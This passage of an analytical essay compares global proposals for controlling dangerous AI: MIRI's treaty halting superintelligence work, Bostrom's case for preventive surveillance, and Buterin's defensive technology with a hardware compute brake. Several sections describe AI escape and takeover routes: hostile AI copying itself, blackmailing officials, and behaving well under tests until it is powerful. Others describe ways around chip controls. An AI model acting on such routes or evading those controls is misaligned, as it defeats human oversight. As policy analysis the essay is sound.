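Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. The treaty's articles contain no exit condition, and its duration is unlimited. In the accompanying paper, they suggest that leaders might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that their methods would work on an ASI, and strong controls against misuse and proliferation are in place. A cautious AI project under global monitoring would then build the ASI.

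These are sensible goals, but it would be hard to tell when the world had achieved them. The paper doesn't specify which experts have to agree, or who decides whether the record is long enough. It adds that leaders may also want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability first. Governments have never completely solved any of these problems, so anyone who wanted the halt to continue could always cite one of them as a reason.

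The research restrictions could also make the first condition harder to meet. Nora Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that researchers learn to align AI by building systems, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. During a pause they can test their ideas only on models that already exist. Belrose thinks alignment research achieved little before 2020 because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory.

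The treaty's supporters could answer that today's models still misbehave in many ways that nobody can fix, and that the technical body can permit larger runs for safety tests. That would give researchers years of useful work. But Scher and colleagues think the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems too capable to control. If so, a long record of success with weaker models wouldn't show that the methods work on an ASI, and a careful Council might never be satisfied.

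Even a successful end to the halt would leave a lot of control in place. The safe ASI project would need global monitoring, and somebody would still have to stop people from building an unsafe ASI elsewhere, so inspections would probably continue.

### Leaving the treaty

A country can withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It must also help the coalition confirm that it can no longer develop dangerous AI. After it leaves, other members may still attack it if it seems to be working towards ASI. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. For example, a state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice without giving up its chemical industry.

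There is a good reason to make the AI treaty hard to leave. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. If leaving the AI treaty were easy, a state could collect AI chips as a trusted member and then race for ASI, and its rivals might leave too.

But the terms reach far beyond ASI. The draft defines a chip as "advanced" if it was made with a 28-nanometre process, which dates from around 2011, or anything newer. Manufacturers use such chips in cars, televisions and wireless equipment, so a departing country would lose much of its electronics industry along with its supercomputers. Like any other country outside the treaty, it would then need the technical body's permission to buy even these ordinary chips from members.

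The rule would also be much easier to enforce against Portugal than against China. The paper acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and it mentions stronger ones, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. With those installed, even a superpower could not leave with its AI chips working, and each government would have to trust the other never to use the switch for any other purpose.

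### The case against a lasting halt

Belrose thinks that governments are unlikely to agree on a global pause, and that it would do more harm than good if they did. The global institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny more likely, and Belrose counts such tyranny as an existential catastrophe in itself. A pause would also push research underground or into countries with looser rules. It would get harder to enforce every year as chips became cheaper and smaller, and the debate over when to lift it would become a culture war that had little to do with safety.

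Belrose refers readers to Matthew Barnett on the danger of tyranny. Barnett is a participant in the same debate, not the Barnett who co-wrote the treaty. He compares AI to tax havens. Governments have a strong common interest in closing tax havens, but some always find it profitable to remain one, and a country that defected from an AI pause could become far richer than any tax haven. As training became cheaper, enforcement would also have to cover individuals and what they publish. Barnett concludes, with some uncertainty, that a halt of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

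Barnett also expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default, though not necessarily forever. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's government suspended its older nuclear plants for three months, and the country later closed all its reactors. Pauses aren't always extended. Biologists who stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed them soon afterwards under safety guidelines. But they could test the danger in a laboratory a little at a time. If the worry is that an AI will behave well until it is powerful enough not to, good behaviour during tests is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

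The draft treaty addresses some of these objections by controlling more. Belrose objected that most pause proposals left out hardware research, so chips would be 16 times better value after ten years and AI would leap ahead when the pause ended. Scher and colleagues would ban that research and let the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes. This addresses the sudden leap, but a treaty about AI then also governs chip design and manufacturing. The ban on publishing and teaching similarly addresses the spread of better algorithms by openly imposing, from the first day, some of the controls that critics feared would come later.

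Whether the rest follows depends on how much computing power dangerous AI comes to need. While it takes a large data centre, governments can enforce a halt with inspectors, export controls and several thousand interviews, which falls far short of a police state. If a home computer becomes enough, they have to search homes or accept that the halt has failed. The treaty proposal rejects home searches as wrong, so under it the halt would presumably end there. Barnett's argument is strongest against people who would insist on continuing the halt, as a government might well do if it believed a single failure would kill everyone.

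### Comparing two kinds of tyranny

Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they think the alternative is worse. If a company built an ASI that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with hardly any public oversight. The treaty would prevent this and give the world time to set up better institutions. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research.

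This is a reasonable argument for preferring the treaty to a race, but it doesn't show that the treaty would stay narrow. If the risk of lasting tyranny were 20% with a race and 8% with the treaty, the treaty would be the better choice. But 8% would still be a terrible risk, and a version with tighter limits on data and a fixed end date might lower it to 3%. Someone can ask for those limits and still prefer the treaty to a race.

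The comparison also fits poorly with the authors' other beliefs. An ASI gives its owners unrivalled power only if it obeys them, and the authors expect that developers won't know how to make it obey. They think a race would most likely kill everybody, including the owners. That is a much stronger reason to accept the treaty's dangers than the threat of a corporate dictatorship, but it could also justify almost any extension of the controls.

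The treaty also would not remove the power to be gained from the first ASI. When the halt ended, the members of the Council would have the best information about the world's chips and researchers, and would oversee the project that builds the first ASI. They might share power more fairly than a private company would, particularly if they distrust each other, but the draft leaves the terms of sharing to later negotiations.

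### Force that people can predict

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) defends MIRI's treaty and openly acknowledges that it rests on force. He distinguishes this from ordinary violence by comparing it to taxation, where the state will eventually use force against people who refuse to pay, but everybody knows the rule and can avoid force by paying. He thinks a ban on ASI should work the same way. The allies would tell every government in advance that they would destroy an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed, hoping they never had to. If North Korea built one with stolen chips, for example, he would accept a conventional airstrike on it despite the country's nuclear weapons. He wants leaders to say this plainly because wars often start when one side misreads the other's warnings.

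The essay appeared after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yudkowsky argues that such attacks are useless as well as wrong. If one company closed, others would buy its chips, and if one researcher stopped work, somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. He therefore argues that only a rule that applies everywhere can prevent ASI.

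The reasoning is much like that of his 2022 essay, but the treaty is almost the reverse of burning all GPUs, in which one developer destroys everyone's chips without asking. Under the treaty, governments announce the rule first, let owners keep their chips under supervision, and use force only against those who break the rule. The treaty also doesn't require anyone to build and align an AGI first. But both plans must cover the whole world, and neither has a fixed end.

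Yudkowsky rejects the claim that this requires a worldwide tyranny. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons, and they were wrong. For nearly everybody, a law against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and a secret data centre would add very little to what they are already forbidden to do.

One commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence, but doubted that states would reliably provide it. Governments often make exceptions to their own rules, such as by choosing whom to prosecute, and some are hostile to any accountability. This doubt matters because the treaty would have every member state, including the most repressive, keep track of its AI researchers.

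The research ban is also much less predictable than the data centre rule. Unlike building a billion-dollar data centre, discovering a banned method can happen by accident, so the draft provides a way to report it. The Director-General can change overnight what counts as banned, and officials may be unable to explain the exact limits without revealing the ideas they want to suppress. Eight H100s, which cost around $250,000 at 2025 prices, were enough for about half of the innovations in Scher's sample, so many people who could never afford a data centre would have to guess where those limits lie.

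## Bostrom's case for global preventive policing

Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to inspect people's home computers, even to stop ASI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a harder case, in which anyone can make a weapon of mass destruction at home. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he argues that such a civilisation would probably have to watch everybody all the time to survive, so his proposal covers everyone from the start.

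### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom illustrates the danger by changing one historical fact. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that Szilard instead finds a way to make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

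None of the obvious responses works. If Szilard keeps quiet, other physicists will make the same discovery, and if he explains why they should stop publishing, he spreads the discovery himself. The government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would remain for years. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and police raid homes for forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

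The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that over 99% of people strongly oppose.
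- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

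Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he writes that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warns against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases. The lack of a demonstrated trend is some reassurance, but a single sufficiently bad invention would be enough to make the hypothesis true.

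### Why the police would have to stop nearly everyone

Bostrom considers several milder responses. Ending all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing only the dangerous research can buy time. Threats of punishment work on most people, but not on those who don't care what happens to them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to this group.

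Bostrom guesses that halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose that 10,000 people are willing to attack, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. All 10,000 would certainly be enough, and half of them would still be enough with a probability of 92%. Police who stopped 99 out of every 100 attackers would only halve the risk, because the remaining hundred would be enough with a probability of 50%.

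This is why Bostrom asks for "extremely effective preventive policing", which means catching people while they are still preparing. Every state would have to do it. He compares a country that refused because it valued privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

Policing individuals doesn't help when the states themselves are the danger. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets whichever nuclear power strikes first destroy the other's weapons, so that each might attack out of fear of the other. Preventing this would require an institution that could compel every state to cooperate. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would also suffice. That comes close to a pivotal act, although Bostrom says only that it would be sufficient, not that it would be legitimate.

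### The high-tech panopticon

A panopticon was originally a design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby.

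If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a large monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most buildings and cars. Encrypting messages wouldn't hide them, because the cameras would record what people type and what appears on their screens.

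Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 figure is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost. The number of officers needed would depend largely on how often the AI raised an alarm. If it flagged each person once a year and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would occupy about 670,000 full-time officers. At one alarm per person per day, they would occupy over 240 million.

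Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly save money even without preventing any catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. But the hypothesis supports suppressing only acts that almost everyone condemns, such as blowing up a city, while the savings come from using the tags against burglars as well. The system would therefore have a second purpose from the start, though this isn't quite function creep in Koops's sense, since Bostrom states that purpose openly.

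He suggests several safeguards. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until an investigation needed them. Other people and AI systems would monitor the officers. In one variant, an anonymised clip goes to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. With one alarm per person per year, everyone would have to watch about 100 clips a year.

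A more ambitious safeguard is "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must give permission before the system can operate and each official sees only the information they need. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental obstacle to a system that both works well and resists misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

### Building it without switching it on

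Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build any of this after a black ball appeared. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anybody could use it to kill millions. Governments might then have days or hours to respond, but the panopticon would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused.

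Bostrom acknowledges the dangers of such a system. In a later article, *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), he and Matthew van der Merwe call it "turnkey totalitarianism", write that developing it "means incurring a risk, even if the key isn't turned", and admit that "None of this seems very appealing." In the original paper, Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He adds that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks, and claims only to have found one considerable reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against other considerations.

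Bostrom says that the period of vulnerability to a particular technology ends when people can affordably prevent it from doing unacceptable damage. That would be a reasonable condition for ending emergency surveillance. But the standby system is supposed to protect against inventions that nobody has foreseen, so it would have to remain in place for as long as people kept inventing things.

### Innocent people and new uses

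Bostrom expects that the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter if attackers had already destroyed a few cities. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people. Even that ratio assumes a remarkably accurate test, with a false positive rate of only one in 10,000. If the rate were 1%, the police would have to jail 80 million innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter. Bostrom also mentions gentler options, such as denying suspects dangerous equipment or making only people on a watch list wear tags. These would harm innocent people much less, but a watch list doesn't stop an attacker who isn't on it.

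In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022), Catherine Brewer argues that surveillance would discourage people from exploring strange ideas even if good people ran an effective system that the whole world had voted for. Under more realistic conditions, governments would also extend it to other offences, since the cameras would already be there and each extension would cost little. Some would use it to stop peaceful protests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites a finding by the researcher Steven Feldstein that even democracies with strong oversight frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

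Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk is a condition that might lead to harm later. Emergency powers aimed at risks can therefore spread much further than those aimed at threats, and they fear that a global security elite would exercise these powers in humanity's name. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, also worry about misuse and want the field to make its policy recommendations more democratic.

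In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures become more drastic only in proportion to the danger. This defence works well for a danger that people can see and measure, but it is much weaker for the standby system, because nobody can say what response to an unknown invention would be proportionate.

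### A government that nobody can remove

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would itself be an existential risk. To prevent dangerous inventions, the government would first have to stay in power, so it would have a reason to hunt down dissidents as well as bomb-makers. If 15% of humanity resisted and the government killed them, it would have caused exactly the devastation that Bostrom wants to prevent. Tabarrok points out that states have come closest to killing that share of humanity. The Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population, and the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's.

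A world government might prevent wars like the Mongols', but it would not stop a state from massacring its own people, who would have no foreign country to flee to. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defended Bostrom, noting that he acknowledges these dangers and never presents surveillance as a complete answer. Tabarrok conceded that some of the essay's language had been sloppy. This corrects the account of what Bostrom recommends but does not reduce the risk of a permanent tyranny.

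Central control could also create new risks. Brewer expects people who want to cause a catastrophe to seek jobs in the surveillance administration, and everyone else to prepare less for disasters because they trust the system to prevent them. Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to totalitarianism, which makes more people want to destroy civilisation. In the example above, if repression increased the number of willing attackers from 10,000 to 100,000, police who stopped 99% of them would miss 1,000 instead of 100, and the chance of devastation would rise from 50% to 75%.

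The main example of this circle is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel can't show how common such people are. Ćirković would rather work against totalitarianism and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could avoid the black balls. But such a map would also help anyone who wanted to find one, and Szilard faced the same problem.

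Bostrom responds to the danger of tyranny by arguing that a careful surveillance project, begun in calm times, might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would rush into after a disaster. He adds that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Both replies are reasonable if a black ball is likely and the safeguards hold, but he doesn't estimate how likely either condition is.

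### When the argument applies to AI

Bostrom's case for watching everyone applies to AI only if small groups can build or run a catastrophic AI and governments can't stop them by controlling a scarce resource they need. Bostrom mentions a different AI danger, a race in which the leading developer launches an unsafe superintelligence because it would otherwise lose to someone more reckless. Making every citizen wear a surveillance tag would do little to prevent that. Preventing it would take an agreement between governments or some other control over the few developers in the race.

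For now, the largest training runs, like real atomic bombs, need an ingredient that is hard to get, in this case AI chips rather than enriched uranium. A chip-based ban is meant to work without the police watching every person, which Bostrom concludes is necessary when the ingredients are everywhere. His premise about states still applies, since some may refuse to join the ban.

Bostrom favors controlling bottlenecks where they exist. In biotechnology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesize DNA for customers, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. The draft treaty's monitored sites follow the same logic. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may be temporary.

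Governments would also have to stop different people. Only someone with very unusual motives would blow up a city, but if Yudkowsky is right, a company could kill everyone by accident while trying to make money. Many more people would therefore want to build the dangerous technology, and far fewer than 99% of the public might object. But fines and prison deter people who hope to get rich, so governments could discourage most of them without constantly filming them. Freedom tags would work poorly on the rest, because an AI agent can start a training run without anyone touching a keyboard, so governments would have to monitor the computers too.

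If home computers eventually become powerful enough to create dangerous AI, the ingredients will be everywhere and a chip ban will no longer avoid Bostrom's premise. His point about timing then becomes a problem for the ban's supporters, because a surveillance system takes years to build. A government determined to stop every dangerous AI would have to start work on the system while the ban was still working, unless it expected defences against AI to be good enough by the time the ban failed.

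## Buterin's defensive technology and temporary compute stop

Bostrom wants the police to catch attackers while they are still preparing, because nobody could stop the easily made bomb he imagines once it exists. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, would rather make attacks fail. If every building filtered viruses out of its air, the police would have less reason to hunt for people who might release one.

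In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin set out an approach he calls d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants inventors to speed up work on technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. In a second essay, *d/acc* (2025), he proposed a worldwide cut in computing power, lasting a year or two, as a fallback in case dangerous AI arrives before these defences.

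### Filters, secure software and fact-checks

In biology, Buterin hopes for a world that detects a new pandemic automatically and has a vaccine that people can make locally and give themselves, all within a month. Until then, ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light would slow the spread. In an outbreak he imagines for 2042, people carry pocket air testers that detect the virus. About 60% of them put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease is gone in two months. The effects of these measures multiply, which makes the scenario more plausible than it may sound. If each case would normally infect three people and cleaner air halved that, masks and staying at home would only need to prevent a third of the remaining infections to stop the outbreak growing.

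Buterin's plans for cybersecurity include browsers that isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, secure chips in phones, and mathematical proofs that a program does what it should. He points out that anyone who can hack digital wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has not been stolen in over a decade. That is decent evidence that defenders can hold off human hackers, but little evidence that they could hold off superhuman ones.

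Buterin treats information separately because people often can't agree on who the attacker is. He likes Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter (now X), which displays notes that users across the political spectrum approve of. He also wants physical infrastructure that lets people live without long supply chains, since he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.

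Most of these defences, such as air filters, can stay in place forever because they don't restrict what anyone does. But some collect data. Early warning of a pandemic relies on analysing social media posts and testing sewage, which can also show which neighbourhoods use illegal drugs. To protect privacy, Buterin proposes cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact about themselves, such as their citizenship, without revealing who they are. These tools should work well for personal records, but they can't stop the police from testing sewage for drugs.

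### Why Buterin distrusts central control

Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even despots used to depend on local officials with limited attention, so their opponents could always regroup somewhere distant. Buterin fears that AI will remove this protection by letting a five-person board watch and control an entire country, with robot soldiers that never refuse an order. He adds that a central authority can itself create a danger or handle one badly, and complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

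Buterin describes a pivotal act as one that would leave humans in charge of a world where defence is easier. That aim is close to his own, but he objects that people don't trust anyone with the power to build the AI for it. In nine small polls on social media, he asked whether people would prefer to let one organisation monopolise advanced AI for a decade or delay it by a decade for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. His respondents aren't a representative sample of humanity, but the result held whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body.

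He isn't confident that competition would keep power spread out either. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if all AIs improve exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if progress is faster than exponential, a small lead grows. In the worst case, one developer suddenly discovers something, such as a way to get 100 times as much computing, and uses it to find every other improvement before anyone else.

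Buterin's latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), argues against a plan that the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under the plan, careful companies would build very powerful AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), the plan also involves halting rival development worldwide, which would make it a pivotal act even though it isn't called one. Buterin argues that if several laboratories tried this, each could see the others' decisions as dangerous, which is similar to Critch's worry about rivals.

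### An emergency brake for data centres

Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They told him that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build defences. Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that by November 2026 Buterin also supported slowing the race to build AI data centres.

Buterin's preferred regulation is legal liability. Users, and if necessary the companies that develop or offer AI, would have to pay for the harm it causes. So would the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into during a catastrophe, which would give everyone a strong reason to secure their computers. This approach needs no inspectors, but a dentist whose old office computer was hacked could be liable for a small share of the damage.

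Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for one or two years, but only if liability were too weak. One way to do this would be to require owners to register their hardware and prove where it is. He prefers a method based on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

Manufacturers would add a secure module to all new industrial AI hardware. Every week, the module would check for new signatures from three major international bodies, including at least one with no military ties. The hardware would stop if any of the three signatures was missing.

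The same signatures would work on any device, so once the three bodies had published them for one data centre, every other data centre in the world could use them. The bodies therefore could not keep American chips running while stopping Chinese ones. They also wouldn't need to know who owns a chip or what it is doing, whereas Critch's pulse emitters depend on a detector that can recognise rogue AI.

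Since the brake works only on hardware that contains the module, manufacturers would have to start installing it years before the emergency. If every new chip had the module, the world's computing power doubled every year, and nobody retired old chips, the brake would cover 90% of computing power after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. Governments could reach those levels sooner by scrapping older chips, but they would first have to find them.

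Requiring all three signatures lets any one body stop most of the world's AI computing, even if the other two object. But a body could also cause a stop by mistake, under pressure from a government, or because somebody had destroyed its key. If each body had a 2% chance per year of failing to sign for a bad reason, the chance of an unjustified stop would be nearly 6% per year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to about 0.1% at most, but two careless bodies could then keep the chips running despite the third's concerns.

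### What a year or two would buy

Buterin thinks that a year of work in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency, which seems too generous. Even the Covid vaccine effort achieved only a tenfold gain, taking under a year instead of the usual ten or so. Vaccine developers also had all their usual equipment, whereas a compute stop would switch off most of the AI that defenders might use to design vaccines or find software flaws.

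Better algorithms would offset part of the cut while it lasted. If the computing needed for training falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, developers would make up for a 90% cut in 2.1 years and a 99% cut in 4.2 years. At the tenfold rate that Anson Ho now considers most likely, they would need one year and two years. Progress would probably be slower than this, as it would be after a burning of all GPUs, so even the 90% cut might last long enough. But developers would still have the improvements when the chips came back on, and AI might then advance very suddenly.

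Buterin calls both liability and the computing stop stopgaps, because he expects laptops to be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years. That assumes fast progress. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has about a million times the capacity of a home computer that is a tenth as fast as one H100. Better algorithms and faster hardware would together have to bring a 16-fold gain every year for the home computer to catch up in five years. With a threefold gain every year, it would take more than twelve years.

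Buterin doesn't propose extending controls to laptops if they become capable of dangerous training, as a treaty cap on training would eventually have to. Unlike most pauses, his proposal includes a plan for what happens next. People are supposed to use the time to build defences that work without the stop.

### What the chips guarantee and what people promise

The one- or two-year limit is a promise that nothing in the proposed hardware enforces. Restarting needs the consent of all three bodies, so any one of them could prolong the stop indefinitely by refusing to sign. Buterin does not suggest a timer, but engineers could design the module to let the chip run again after, say, 104 weeks without signatures. The hardware would then enforce the limit, although a developer of dangerous AI could simply wait for the stop to end.

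The exemption for consumer hardware is also mostly a matter of policy. Buterin wants to avoid "spy chips or kill switches" in laptops, and hopes the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage people from extending the scheme to consumer devices. But most phones and games consoles already go online every day, and few owners would notice one more check in the background. Once a cluster of gaming PCs could train a dangerous AI, officials would have a good safety reason to ask for the extension and a tested module to implement it.

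Surveillance would be light at first. Publishing a signature reveals nothing about the people who use it, and inspectors would only need to check a random sample of industrial hardware for working modules. Registering hardware and verifying its location would be simpler but would involve much more surveillance, because it would create a list of who owns the world's AI chips and where they keep them.

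The all-or-nothing rule is the strongest technical limit in the design, but it holds only while the module's program and keys stay the same. Eventually, somebody would probably have to replace a stolen key or a signing body that had closed down. Remote updates would carry the same risk as updates to Critch's detector, because an update could require different signatures in different countries and turn the brake into a tool for sanctions. Fixing the keys permanently would prevent this, but losing a single key could then disable almost every AI chip in the world.

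Buterin hopes the rule will also make it hard to exempt armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence. A government could get around the rule by ordering some chips made without the module. Inspectors might find these chips in a commercial data centre, but few armies would let inspectors in.

The signing bodies could also misuse the brake without changing it. One of them might demand money or a political concession for its weekly signature. Such threats would probably be rare, because a refusal to sign would hurt the body's own supporters as much as everyone else. But the more hospitals, banks and power companies depended on AI, the more governments would give up to avoid a stop.

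Buterin does not name the three bodies, or say how anyone would choose or replace them. Freese (2026), in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns*, argues that a pause button is mainly a question of political authority, and that somebody outside the race needs the legitimate power to press it. Coinlive quotes another critic, who called the cut naive without military enforcement and was sure such enforcement would not happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult.

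### When one successful attack is enough

Even if the compute stop worked perfectly, the defences would have to be good enough by the time it ended. Yudkowsky doesn't think they could be. In the attack he describes in *AGI Ruin*, tiny machines spread through the air, hide in people's blood and strike everyone at the same time. A system that recognises a pandemic by its first cases would be useless against this attack, because there would be no cases to detect before everyone was struck.

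Researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory made a more general version of this argument in 2025. They argued that a defender has to protect every weak point because an attacker needs only one. They accepted the common comparison of good defences to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up, but pointed out that it doesn't hold if success in a single domain, such as biological weapons, is enough to take over the world.

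As a hypothetical example, if an attacker has to get through three independent layers of defence that each fail 10% of the time, the attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts. But if there are five separate ways to take over the world, each with a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries them all has a nearly 10% chance. If hacking is one of those five, adding layers of defence against it doesn't reduce the risk from the other four.

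An attack may also cost far less than the defence against it. One group with a laboratory might be able to release a new virus, while protecting everyone from it could mean improving the air in hundreds of millions of buildings. The researchers rate biology as currently strongly favouring offence. Buterin doesn't regard one domain that favours offence as a failure in itself, and he is right about ordinary wars and crimes, where an advantage in one area can make up for a weakness in another. The dispute is about whether any single weakness could be fatal.

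Defenders also have to obey the law, while a hostile AI could steal money, blackmail officials and copy itself onto other people's servers. A private security company's AI is allowed to protect its clients' computers but usually not to break into the attacker's. A police AI has to stay within its own country and wait for a crime, so it could do nothing about an AI that gained power purely by persuading people. An army or an intelligence service has more freedom, but another state might treat its operations as acts of war.

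The law helps defenders too, because they can raise money openly, hire staff and call on the authorities. The researchers conclude that the balance is uncertain, but they still recommend many layers of defence.

If lawful defence turned out to be too weak, governments could give defensive AIs more freedom, for instance by letting them search private computers without a warrant. The researchers warn that such laws might themselves threaten citizens. Passing them is the most likely way for Buterin's approach to turn into the kind of control he wants to avoid, because after a near-disaster, governments can grant search powers much faster than people can install better software.

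### Putting resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason for relying on defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society has to be able to cope with their misuse whether or not anyone aligns or restricts the best ones. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central".

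They also disagree with Yudkowsky about speed. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. For example, an AI may find a promising drug in a day, but clinical trials still take years. They complain that some of the industry's strongest critics share many AI company leaders' belief that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. Their position follows from their earlier view, set out in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet and not a separate species.

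If they are right, attackers will face delays too. An AI that designs a virus still needs someone to make it, and defenders have a chance to notice at every step. But the obstacles they describe, such as regulations, safety rules and slow organisations, hold back law-abiding defenders more than criminals, who don't need anyone's approval. Clinical trials, which they give as an example, would delay a vaccine without slowing the virus. A hospital that wants new air filters also has to find the money and wait for a builder.

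For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions as well as protect them, for instance by making drug testing faster. They oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake, but they accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, so a short computing stop doesn't necessarily conflict with their position.

The Observatory's researchers doubt that defence is neglected, since cybersecurity and public health are large professions that already use AI when it helps. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports new money for defence too, a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But large professions can still leave important work undone. Buterin argues that air filters, open-source vaccines and the obscure software everyone relies on are public goods, which benefit so many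 people that no company can charge for their full value.

Wide access to strong models would make these defences more important and the compute stop less useful. Buterin's alternative to Alexander's plan includes publicly available models, which EconoTimes reports he values partly because they give more people defensive tools. But anyone who had already downloaded such a model, including an attacker, could keep running it on exempt consumer hardware throughout a worldwide stop.

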